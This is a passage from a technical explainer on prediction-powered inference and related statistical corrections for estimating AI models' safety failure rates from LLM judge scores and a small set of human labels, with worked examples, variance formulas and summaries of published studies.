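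The proof that this is right on average, however bad the judge, takes three lines:

$$E[\bar S_U] = E[S]$$
$$E[\bar S_L - \bar Y] = E[S] - E[Y]$$
$$E[\hat\theta_{PPI}] = E[S] - (E[S] - E[Y]) = E[Y] = \theta$$

Nothing in it concerns the judge's accuracy. The judge's average score enters twice with opposite signs and cancels.

The second line does require the labelled responses to be a random sample. If annotators had read only flagged responses, the average error on them would be 60 percentage points, and the formula would give 8% − 60% = −52%.

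Both samples also have to come from the same population, or *E*[*S*] will differ between the first line and the second. It can differ even when one model wrote every response. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that companies often update language models without notice. If one version of the judge scored the labelled responses and a later version scored the rest, the measured error is only the earlier version's.

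Finally, the judge must be settled before anyone uses the labels. Suppose a developer puts all 500 labelled responses into the judge's prompt as examples, and the judge reproduces their labels perfectly. Its measured error is then zero, so the evaluator subtracts nothing and the estimate is just the judge's raw flag rate on the other 20,000 responses.

Mozer describes a related mistake in comparing two models. An evaluator labels responses from both, pools the labels to get one average error, and subtracts it from both flag rates. The correction cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so any bias the judge had in comparing the models remains. For the earlier pair of models with failure rates of 4% and 2%, the estimated gap would stay at 1.5 points instead of the true 2, however many labels the evaluator collected. The evaluator has to correct each model's flag rate with labels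 from that model's responses.

### Why plain PPI can be worse than no judge

An estimate that is right on average can still be noisy. The variance of PPI is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{PPI}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(S-Y)}{n}$$

The invented judge disagrees with people on 5.6% of responses, with false alarms on 4.8% and missed failures on 0.8%. Its average error is 0.04, so the variance of the error is 0.056 − 0.04², or 0.0544. The variance of the human label is only 0.0384, so averaging 500 of the judge's errors gives a noisier result than averaging 500 human labels. The variance of the corrected estimate is 0.0736/20,000 + 0.0544/500, which gives a standard error of 1.06 percentage points, compared with 0.88 from the human labels alone.

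Rewriting the estimate shows what went wrong:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar S_U - \bar S_L)$$

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human labels alone. In the unlucky sample, the judge's flag rate was 2 percentage points higher on the labelled responses than on the others. Plain PPI subtracts all 2 points from the human estimate, as though each extra flag meant an extra failure. But 40% of flagged responses and 0.87% of passed ones are failures, so each extra flag adds only 0.39 failures on average. The right deduction is therefore about 0.8 points, which is closer to the 0 deducted when using human labels alone than to the 2 deducted by plain PPI.

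When there are many more unlabelled responses than labelled ones, plain PPI helps only if flagged responses are at least 50 percentage points more likely to be failures than passed ones. With 20,000 unlabelled responses and 500 labelled ones, the threshold is 51 points. No judge can meet this threshold if most of its flags are false alarms, which is common when failures are rare. At a 4% failure rate and 80% sensitivity, the invented judge would need a specificity of about 97% for plain PPI to do as well as the human labels alone. If the failure rate were 20%, the same judge's flagged responses would be 75 points more likely to be failures than its passed ones, and plain PPI would cut the standard error from 1.79 points to 1.30.

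### Putting a weight on the judge

Since λ = 1 is often wrong, the evaluator can choose a better value. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proposed this in *PPI++* (2023). Any value of λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the bracket it multiplies is zero on average. The value with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,S)}{\text{Var}(S)}\times\frac{N}{N+n}$$

For a yes-or-no judge, the first fraction is simply the gap in failure rates between flagged and passed responses. Here that is 0.0288/0.0736, or 0.39, and the second fraction brings it down to 0.38. The variance becomes

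$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge score and the human label. For the invented judge ρ² is 0.29, which gives a standard error of 0.74 points. In the unlucky sample, the estimate is 4.8% minus 0.38 × 2 points, or 4.0%.

| Method | Estimate from the unlucky sample | Standard error (percentage points) |
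|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.8% | 0.88 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.2% | 1.38 |
| PPI | 2.8% | 1.06 |
| PPI++ | 4.0% | 0.74 |
| Calibration function (below) | 4.0% | 0.74 |

The weight matters even more for judges that score on their own scale. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) tested the formulas on public data where people had compared answers from language models and various evaluator models had scored the same answers. With 100 human labels, the mean squared error in a model's win rate was 0.0014 using labels alone and 0.495 using plain PPI, which correspond to typical errors of under 4 and about 70 percentage points. Some evaluators' scores tracked human preferences but were on nothing like a scale from 0 to 1, so subtracting them from human labels made no sense. Rescaling the scores with a straight line fitted to the same 100 labels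 brought the error to 2.4% below that of the labels alone. On a second set of data, where the question was whether an answer was correct, the improvement was 9.8%.

Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that PPI++ and this straight-line rescaling are equivalent in large samples. The standard PPI++ software doesn't quite match this rescaling because it keeps λ between 0 and 1. Removing that restriction reduced the error in 29 of 30 configurations on three scientific and census datasets.

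### The calibration function

The most precise method asks what each judge score is worth in failures. The calibration function, μ(*s*), is the expected human label given the score *s*. For a yes-or-no judge it has only two values, which in the unlucky sample are 20/50 for flagged responses and 4/450 for passed ones. The evaluator replaces every judge score, in both samples, with its value, then averages and adds a correction from the labelled sample:

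$$\hat\theta_{eff} = \frac{1}{N+n}\sum_{\text{all}}\hat\mu(S_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(S_i)\big)$$

The judge flagged 1,650 of the 20,500 responses, so the first sum is 0.0805 × 0.40 + 0.9195 × 0.0089, or 4.0%. The second sum is exactly zero here because each value of μ̂ is the average label of its own group. This calculation uses the same reweighting that corrects for labelling flagged and passed responses at different rates, applied after a random draw.

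Chen and colleagues use semiparametric efficiency theory to show that no well-behaved estimator can have a smaller variance in large samples unless it uses information beyond the data. For a yes-or-no judge, maximum likelihood and the best version of PPI++ also reach this minimum. Maximum likelihood finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed counts most probable. All three methods come to 0.74 points on the example. Rogan-Gladen starts from the same three quantities as maximum likelihood but does far worse because it leaves out the count of failures in the labelled sample. Chen and colleagues prove that it is never more precise than plain PPI, and that it is equally precise only when the judge is perfect.

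The methods differ in precision when the judge gives grades. A weight can only stretch or shrink the judge's scale, so it cannot correct for grades that are unevenly spaced in quality, for example when 2 is slightly better than 1 but 3 is much better than 2. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts responses into three grades. They set the true average quality at 1 and 2 for the lower grades and varied it from 3 to 9 for the top grade. All the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But as the top grade's average quality rose above 3, the methods that learned a separate value for each grade, or a smooth curve, gave narrower intervals than PPI++, and plain PPI gave the widest.

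For scores with many levels, van der Laan and van der Laan recommend isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the score rises. It needs no tuning, and in large samples it is at least as precise as any other rising transformation of the score. With few labels, they suggest the straight line because it is more stable.

The calibration function can also use information that the judge was not given or used badly. If the judge scores prompts in one language too harshly, the evaluator can let μ depend on the language as well as the score.

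### When one of two things is right

When annotators label some responses at higher rates than others, the same idea takes a more general form. Let *R* be 1 for labelled responses and 0 for the rest, let π be each response's chance of getting a label, and let *g* be any guess at the calibration function:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N+n}\sum_{\text{all}}\left[g(S_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\big(Y_i-g(S_i)\big)\right]$$

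Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting. In large samples it gives the right answer if either π or *g* is right, a property they call double robustness.

Suppose annotators labelled 250 flagged and 250 passed responses, but someone lost the record and the evaluator treats the 500 as a random sample. The evaluator's labelling chances are then wrong. Plain PPI also uses the wrong *g*, the judge's own score. The judge flagged 50% of the labelled sample and people found 20.4% failures, so plain PPI subtracts the 29.6-point difference from the judge's overall average of 8% and estimates a failure rate of about −22%. Using the calibration function as *g* still gives about 4%, because the annotators picked at random within each group. If the evaluator instead knows the labelling chances but uses the judge's raw scores, the weights alone correct the estimate.

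In an evaluation, the person who draws the sample sets π, so it is known. This is why the methods can work with any judge, even a poor one. The protection is weaker when labels are missing because annotators skipped some responses, since π is then unknown and the calibration function has to be right.

### Tuning on the same labels

The proof for PPI required a judge fixed in advance, and the proof for PPI++ required a fixed weight. In practice, evaluators estimate the weight from the same 500 labels that go into the estimate. The weight and the bracket it multiplies then both depend partly on which examples were drawn, so the average of their product is no longer exactly zero. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes PPI++ slightly biased, and that the usual calculation makes the intervals too narrow because evaluators choose the weight that makes the estimated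 variance smallest and then report that variance.

Cross-fitting fixes the bias. The evaluator splits the labels into two halves of 250, estimates the weight on the first half and uses it to compute an estimate from the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The weight applied to each half doesn't depend on that half's labels, so the three-line proof applies again. The same method works for a calibration function, or for a judge that a developer has trained or prompted with human labels, as long as no response is scored by a version that used that response's label. Evaluators can also split the labels into more than two parts. At the extreme, they refit once for each labelled response, leaving out only that response.

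Each weight now comes from fewer labels, which reduces precision when there are few to begin with. For data that follow a bell curve, Mani and colleagues calculate that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the judge's correlation with people is above 1/√(*n* − 2), or 1/√(*n*/2 − 2) with cross-fitting. At 500 labels these thresholds are 0.04 and 0.06. Almost any useful judge will exceed them, including the invented one, whose correlation is 0.54. At 20 labels the thresholds are 0.24 and 0.35. The formulas for yes-or-no labels are more complicated, but the pattern is similar. Arawjo offers a stricter rule of thumb, based on simulations of small evaluations, that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The invented judge's squared correlation is 0.29, which falls between the two.

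Van der Laan and van der Laan tried the leave-one-out version with as few as 20 labels. The 95% intervals from isotonic regression contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time, and leaving one out raised that to 91% to 93%. But the intervals were wider, and for isotonic regression the typical error increased in 13 of 14 settings.

Rare failures cause a problem that splitting cannot solve. If the labelled sample contains no failures, the estimated covariance between label and score is zero, so the estimated weight is also zero. PPI++ then returns a failure rate of 0%, regardless of the judge's scores on the other 20,000 responses.

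### Earlier versions of the idea

Statisticians worked most of this out decades before language models. Survey researchers had cheap information about everyone, such as census records, and expensive interviews with a few people. Mozer shows that PPI uses the same formula as the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published for survey sampling in 1976, and that PPI++ matches that field's generalised regression estimator. The review *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces the same logic through two-phase sampling, missing data and causal inference.

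Medical statisticians came to this method through work on surrogate outcomes. Pepe proposed an early correction in 1992 for studies that record a cheap surrogate for everyone and the true outcome for some. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published the augmented weighting formula in 1994, and showed that the best function to put in it is the expected value of the missing quantity given everything recorded. They were concerned with missing covariates, but the theory also applies to missing outcomes. In economics, Chen, Hong and Tarozzi (2007), in *Semiparametric efficiency in GMM models with auxiliary data*, derived the smallest achievable variance when a second dataset supplies information on a variable the main one lacks.

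*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) compares the two literatures and shows that the PPI formulas are special cases of the 1994 one. It also notes two differences between a model's prediction and a medical surrogate such as a blood test. A blood test result can be missing because a patient dropped out, but an evaluator can always run the judge. A blood test also gives the doctor new information, while a judge score is only a function of the prompt and response, which the evaluator already has. With unlimited labels, the evaluator could learn to predict the human verdict directly from that text. The judge is useful because 500 labels are far too few to learn this, and the judge has already learned most of it elsewhere.

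Their own method, recalibrated PPI, estimates the calibration function with flexible machine learning and cross-fitting. Following Chen and Chen (2000), they weight the result so that, in large samples, the estimate is no worse than one from the labels alone, even if the function fits badly.

### How the methods compare on data

Chen and colleagues ran all the methods on simulated evaluations of 2,000 responses, with failure rates from 10% to 90%, judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%, and 20, 100 or 200 human labels. They repeated each setting 1,000 times. Intervals around the judge's raw average usually missed the true failure rate. Intervals from the corrected methods mostly covered it about as often as they should, though Rogan-Gladen was still noticeably biased with only 20 labels. PPI++ and the calibration function gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain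 PPI. With the worst judges, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the calibration function.

They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, kept 10% of the votes as human labels, hid the rest, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge everything. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

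| Method | Width of the interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++, calibration function, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |

The judges' raw averages were unreliable. Depending on the judge and the pair, the intervals around them contained the true win rate anywhere from nearly always to never. GPT-5.2 did well on one pair only because its two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

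The comparison doesn't include an estimate from human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes split about evenly, an ordinary 90% interval would be roughly 23 to 26 points wide, which is narrower than any interval in the table. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and there were very few labels. So these results are good evidence about which correction to use, but they don't show that correcting a weak judge was better than dropping it.

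A better judge can help even with very few human labels. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used PPI++ to measure how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Thirty human-labelled queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, and 3,000 judged queries would have reduced it nearly as much.

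### Limiting the judge's error rates

All these methods learn about the judge from the labelled sample. An evaluator who already knew the judge's error rates could do much better. Shen and colleagues derive the variance for that case:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\times\frac{1}{1+\frac{N}{n}\rho^2}$$

In the invented example, the standard error would fall from 0.74 to 0.25 points. The evaluator could then make full use of the 20,000 judge scores, because they would know how to convert flags into failures.

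By the formulas of Shen and colleagues, however, an evaluator who believes the false-alarm rate is 6% when it is 5% will underestimate the failure rate by about 1.2 points, and adding more judge scores will not correct the error. If the assumed false-alarm rate is off by more than about 0.6 points, the evaluator would have done better, on average, to assume nothing. The 500 labels measure that rate only to within about one point, so a precise enough value has to come from another source. A one-point error in the assumed sensitivity moves the estimate by only 0.05 points.

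Shen and colleagues' method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the counts, with the last two restricted to set ranges. These ranges could come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments they come from the labelled sample, as intervals meant to contain the true value with 75% probability. The ranges are wider when there are fewer labels.

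On toxic comments and on unsafe model responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and ordinary maximum likelihood. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were fewest. The models under test were small and old, such as Alpaca-7B. The method accepts a small bias in return for less noise, and each range will miss the true error rate about a quarter of the time. It also uses the same labels both to set the ranges and in the fit, which the authors say their theory does not cover. PPI++ is a safer choice for an evaluator who has to defend a confidence interval.

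### Testing a safety limit

A developer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit, such as 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags. If exactly 5% of responses were failures, the invented judge would flag 8.75% of all responses (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05). The model under test has a flag rate of 8%, which is below this limit.

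But the 8.75% depends on error rates that the evaluator estimated from 500 labels. Feng and colleagues lower the limit to allow for this. Let α be the limit on failures, α′ the matching limit on flags, and FPR the false-alarm rate. For at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is over the limit, the flag rate has to be below

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{N}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

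The three terms under the root are 0.0000040, 0.0000200 and 0.0000893, so the root is 1.06 percentage points. The cut-off is therefore 8.75 − 1.75, or 7.0%. The model's 8% is above the cut-off, so the evaluator cannot certify the model.

An evaluator who treated the estimated error rates as exact would keep only the first term. The cut-off would then be 8.4%, and the model would pass. This model does meet the limit, but the shortcut is dangerous because it loosens the cut-off. A model that failed exactly 5% of the time would have about a 38% chance of passing, instead of the 5% chance the evaluator meant to allow.

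The proper test is safe but weak. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when it is more likely to pass a good model than a test using the human labels alone. The invented judge doesn't meet it, because with 80% sensitivity it would need a specificity of about 98.5%. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, the test did well with good judges, but tests based on PPI usually did better. They prefer their own test because it reports the judge's two error rates, which a developer can use to decide what kind of judge to look for.

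The guarantee relies on bell-curve approximations, and the paper warns that these may be inaccurate when failures are rare. The paper suggests exact binomial limits as a future refinement. It also warns against using the same labels both to pick the best of several judges and to run the test, because the chosen judge's error rates will look better than they are.

A model with a true failure rate of 4% has about a 17% chance of passing a 5% limit with this test, 25% with the 500 human labels alone, and 33% with PPI++. These chances are all too low to be much use to a developer with a safe model to release. With human labels alone, the developer would need about 2,700 of them to raise the chance to 80%.

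## How many human labels a judge can save

The developer needs roughly 2,700 human labels for the 5% limit. A judge can reduce that number by an amount that depends on how closely its scores correlate with the human labels. With the invented judge, the developer would still need about 1,900.

### The efficiency factor

PPI++, with the best weight on the judge, multiplies the variance of the human average by 1 − ρ²*N*/(*N* + *n*), where ρ is the correlation between judge score and human label. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the inverse of that multiplier shows how many times more labels the evaluator would need without the judge:

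$$\text{efficiency factor} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2\frac{N}{N+n}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\quad\text{as } N\to\infty$$

For the invented judge, ρ² is 0.29, so with unlimited judged responses the factor is 1.42, and 500 labels are equivalent to about 708 labels without the judge. With the 20,000 judged responses in the example, the equivalent is 701 labels, and with 5,000 it would be 682. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, added up to 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human labels. It concluded that large volumes of noisy verdicts cannot replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

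Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the squared correlation is also the share of labels saved. With the judge, the evaluator needs 353 human labels to match 500 without it. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it to a tenth requires 0.95.

For a yes-or-no judge, the squared correlation is the product of two familiar quantities:

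$$\rho^2 = J \times \big[P(Y=1\mid S=1)-P(Y=1\mid S=0)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the failure rate among flagged responses minus the failure rate among passed ones. For the invented judge it is 0.39, and 0.75 × 0.39 = 0.29. When failures become rarer, Youden's J stays the same but the gap between the two rates shrinks, because a larger share of the flags are false alarms.

| True failure rate | Share of flags that are failures | ρ² | Efficiency factor |
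|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 4% | 40% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.4% | 6% | 0.04 | 1.05 |

As failures become rarer, the same judge goes from more than doubling the value of the labels to adding almost nothing. At a 4% failure rate, catching every failure would raise its factor to only 1.8, while eliminating its false alarms would raise it to 4.8.

A judge with a large average error can still save human labels, because that error does not appear in the formula. In a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, a judge scored 568 conversations from a safety benchmark and overstated the rate of risky ones by about 13 percentage points. Its correlation with the expert labels was 0.59, so ρ² was about 0.35. The case study used 100 expert labels and 468 conversations that had only a judge score, and for those numbers the formula gives an efficiency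 factor of about 1.4.

### Agreement, bias and ranking

A judge can agree with people often and still save no labels. At a 4% failure rate, a judge that flags a random 4% of responses agrees with people 92.3% of the time, and its flag rate matches the true failure rate on average. But its flags have zero correlation with the human labels, so its efficiency factor is 1.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such judges exist for any level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. A judge with no average error still saves no labels here because the evaluator doesn't know the error is zero and has to estimate it from the labels, which is as hard as estimating the failure rate directly.

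Agreement is also a poor guide to bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement *r* can overstate or understate the failure rate by as much as 1 − *r*, since all its errors may be of one kind. When failures are rare, the range is narrower on one side, because a judge cannot miss more failures than there are. At a 4% failure rate, a judge with 94.4% agreement could overstate the rate by up to 5.6 points but understate it by at most 2.4, since at least 1.6 points of its errors must be false alarms. The bias can also point in opposite directions for two models, so without further assumptions, agreement of *r* on both guarantees the correct ranking only if their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). For models one point apart, agreement must be above 99.5% on each.

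A judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order if they are all more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers become the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets five right and B gets 15. The key is wrong on those 20 questions, so it marks correct answers as mistakes and mistakes as correct. Model A therefore scores 95 although it is 85% accurate, and Model B scores 85 although it is 95% accurate.

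Dorner and colleagues illustrated this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They created fictitious improved versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers, then scored them against GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate. The effect was weaker with real models. Scoring against Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, scrambled the order of the top ten models but didn't fully reverse it. The reversal applies less directly to a safety judge, which reads a response instead of supplying its own answer, but a judge could similarly penalise a model for careful answers that it mistakes for harmful ones.

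A judge with low agreement can still rank models accurately. In another of their tests, a judge picked the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly because its errors did not depend on which model it was scoring.

When two models are compared on the same prompts, the number of human labels a judge can save depends on how closely its rating differences between the two responses correlate with people's. A judge that recognises dangerous prompts but can't tell which of two responses is worse may correlate well with people on each model and still save few human labels in the comparison. Gao and colleagues studied this in machine translation, where people had scored many systems on the same texts. One language-model judge produced very narrow intervals for the difference between two systems, but the intervals contained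 the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. Using different texts for the two systems would have raised the variance of the corrected estimates by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

### The factor-two limit

Let *b* be the share of the evaluated model's responses that people would accept, and let *A* be the share on which the judge agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues prove that

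$$\text{if } 0.5 \le A \le b,\ \text{ then } \rho^2 \le 0.5$$

so the efficiency factor is at most 2. In a test with two possible answers, *A* is the judge's own accuracy, and the condition means that the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates. This is the usual position of someone testing a new model that is better than any available judge.

In a safety evaluation, *b* is the share of safe responses, and the condition means that the judge is wrong at least as often as the model fails. The invented judge is wrong on 5.6% of responses and the model fails on 4%, so the limit applies.

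For a safety judge there is a short argument for why the limit is 2. The judge's errors are its false alarms plus its missed failures. The model's failures are the ones the judge caught plus the ones it missed. If there are at least as many errors as failures, there must be at least as many false alarms as caught failures, so at most half the flags are right. The gap between flagged and passed responses is then at most 0.5. Since J is at most 1, their product is at most 0.5. (Requiring at least 50% agreement rules out judges that are mostly wrong, which would be useful if inverted.)

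In the longer published proof, Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér-Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for unbiased estimates. They show that no unbiased estimate can have lower variance than PPI++ when the responses to label are chosen at random and the evaluator uses only the judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues reach the same minimum for large samples by another route. Dorner and colleagues then write ρ² in terms of the judge's agreement, the model's lead over the judge, and how often the judge recognises a bad response, and maximise over each in turn. The maximum approaches 0.5 when the judge catches every failure, makes as many errors as the model has failures, and both errors and failures become very rare. At a ρ² of 0.5, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 2. At a 4% failure rate, the largest possible reduction is a factor of 1.92.

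If the judge makes every mistake that a better model makes, as in the answer-key example, it never marks those mistakes as wrong, and the efficiency factor is at most 1.125.

The condition would no longer apply to the invented judge if its specificity were above 96.7%, because most of its flags would then be right. It would need a specificity of about 98.2% to reach a factor of 2.

The result is weaker for judges that give probabilities, which are harder to analyse. Dorner and colleagues replace agreement with soft agreement, the average probability that the judge gives to the human verdict after recalibration. If soft agreement is at most *b*, the factor is again at most 2, but they prove this only for PPI++, so another method might do better. They also extend the result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes, with ε below 1, the factor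 is at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could therefore save at most three-quarters of the labels.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible efficiency factor from the correlation between judge and true scores:

| Test | Judge | Best possible efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Several leading models of 2024 | Below 2, except when judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B |
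| MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers | GPT-4 | Close to 2 for some of six models, never above |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | The three top-ranked models | Below 2, even with the strongest judging the weakest |
| MMLU, using the judge's probabilities | Llama 3.1 405B | Below 2 for stronger and slightly weaker models, slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B |

The factor often stayed below 2 even when the judge was the better model, so the theorem's condition is not the only thing that limits a judge's usefulness. Using probabilities helped consistently. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) similarly finds that keeping a model's full probabilities, instead of only its top choice, can substantially change the precision of a human-corrected analysis. The theorem's limit also applies to other cheap labels. For example, if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model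 they evaluate, their verdicts can at most double the value of expert labels.

### What the judge adds to known features

The theorem assumes that the evaluator ignores everything about a prompt except the judge's verdict. Evaluators usually know more, such as the language of the prompt or the kind of attack. Kallus and Mao work out how much a proxy adds when such features are already recorded.

They compare the smallest achievable variance when the proxy is available for no cases, for only the labelled cases, and for every case, and when the true outcome is available for every case. Having the proxy for only the labelled cases does not reduce this variance. Once a person has labelled a response, a judge's verdict on it adds nothing, so running the judge on only the 500 labelled responses would save no labels.

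Kallus and Mao's formula is for the effect of a treatment. For one model's failure rate, with a share *r* of responses labelled at random and recorded features *X*, the reduction in variance from judging every response becomes

$$\frac{1}{N+n}\times\frac{1-r}{r}\times E\big[\text{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X,S]\mid X\big)\big]$$

The second fraction measures how many human labels are missing. It is 40 in the invented example and zero if people have labelled everything. The last term measures how much the judge's verdict helps to predict the human label among responses with the same features. If the judge reacted only to the topic of the prompt, and the topic was already one of the recorded features, this term would be zero, even if the judge's verdicts correlated well with human labels overall.

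A feature of the prompt can also make the judge more useful. Suppose a fifth of the prompts in the invented example contain a known attack, and 16% of responses to those prompts are failures, compared with 1% of responses to the rest. The overall failure rate is still 4%, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. Knowing only whether the prompt contains an attack gives an efficiency factor of 1.10, and the judge alone gives 1.42. Using both gives 1.96, because the evaluator then knows that a flag is right 75% of the time on an attack prompt but only 14% of the time on an ordinary one.

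### Getting past the limit by choosing the labels

The theorem also assumes that evaluators choose the labelled responses at random. In the invented example, the best split of 500 labels between flagged and passed responses was as precise as 1,240 random labels. That is an efficiency factor of about 2.5, or 2.4 if the judged responses are treated as a sample from a larger population, as in the theorem. The judge still meets the condition 0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*, so the improvement comes entirely from not choosing the labelled responses at random.

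Dividing the labels between flagged and passed responses gives only part of the gain. If each group gets labels in proportion to its size, 40 and 460, the standard error is 0.74 points, the same as for PPI++ with a random sample. The rest of the gain comes from labelling flagged responses at a higher rate.

Choosing the labels also changes which of the judge's errors matter most. With unlimited judged responses and a 4% failure rate, the efficiency factors are:

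| Judge | Agreement | Random labels, PPI++ | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 94.4% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 95% | 95.0% | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% | 98.2% | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Reducing a judge's false alarms helps more when the responses to label are picked at random. Catching more failures helps more when we choose which responses to label, because people can check the flagged ones with little effort, while the missed failures are scattered among thousands of safe responses. However, the 5.3 figure is hard to use in practice, because the best split for that judge puts about 250 labels on passed responses. More than half the time, those 250 responses would contain no failures, which makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable.

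Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that other sampling designs might beat the limit. They tested one on MMLU, treating its 57 subjects as separate groups. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B. But this test measures only what the judge adds within each subject. The gain in the invented example comes from grouping responses by the judge's verdict and labelling some groups at a higher rate, neither of which this test does.

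Liu and colleagues group responses by score into ten bins, each holding an equal fraction of the responses. On data where an automatic scorer checked whether the cited evidence supported an answer, each label chosen this way was worth more than two random labels for at least ten of 19 systems, and almost three for the best. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, and checking an answer against its evidence may be such a task. For one system, people's verdicts were identical within each of the five lowest-scoring bins, and moving labels from those bins to the others raised the total gain to about 5.4 times.

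### Newer judges

Most of the judges that Dorner and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. Liu and colleagues tested newer Mistral and Qwen judges on human preferences between two responses. Correcting random samples with those judges' scores gave efficiency factors between about 1.06 and 1.6, still below 2.

Better judges may not overcome the limit in safety evaluations, because the models they evaluate are also becoming safer. Suppose the invented judge halved both its error rates, reaching 90% sensitivity and 97.5% specificity, while the model's failure rate fell from 4% to 2%. Most of the judge's flags would still be false alarms, and its efficiency factor would rise only from 1.4 to 1.6.

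In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people labelled 200 responses, including ten harmful ones that a smaller safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest recent judges, each caught only one of the ten, the same one. Where the smaller judge was uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses and flagged 26% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for the older GPT-4o-mini. The study selected these groups deliberately, so the figures are not overall error rates. They suggest that a stronger judge can raise fewer false alarms but still miss many of the same failures as a weaker one, which would limit how much an evaluator gains by choosing which responses people label.

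## Using labels from one model to estimate another's failure rate

The corrections described so far need human labels on responses from the model under test, and a developer who has just finished a new model may not have any. Suppose the 500 labelled responses in the invented example come from last year's model, which fails 4% of the time, and the 20,000 judged responses come from its successor. The judge has not changed, so the developer could use the old labels to correct the judge's scores for the new model. But the developer can estimate two things from those labels, the judge's error rates and the share of its flags that are right, and a correction based on the first can give a very different failure rate from a correction based on the second.

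### The surrogate index

Economists often have the same gap in their data. A job-training programme may take nine years to show its full effect on employment, and officials have to decide much sooner whether to keep paying for it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets to get an early answer. One records who joined the programme and how they did in the first months, but not the long-term outcome. The other records early results and long-term outcomes for a different group of people, but not whether they joined. An evaluation can have the same layout:

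| Dataset | Which model | Judge score | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged responses from both models | Recorded | Recorded | Missing |
| The 500 labelled responses | Always the old one | Recorded | Recorded |

(The evaluation differs slightly, because all the labelled responses come from the old model. Robbins, Bauhoff and Burgette (2022), in *Data fusion for predicting long-term program impacts*, study this version, in which nobody with a long-term outcome had the treatment.)

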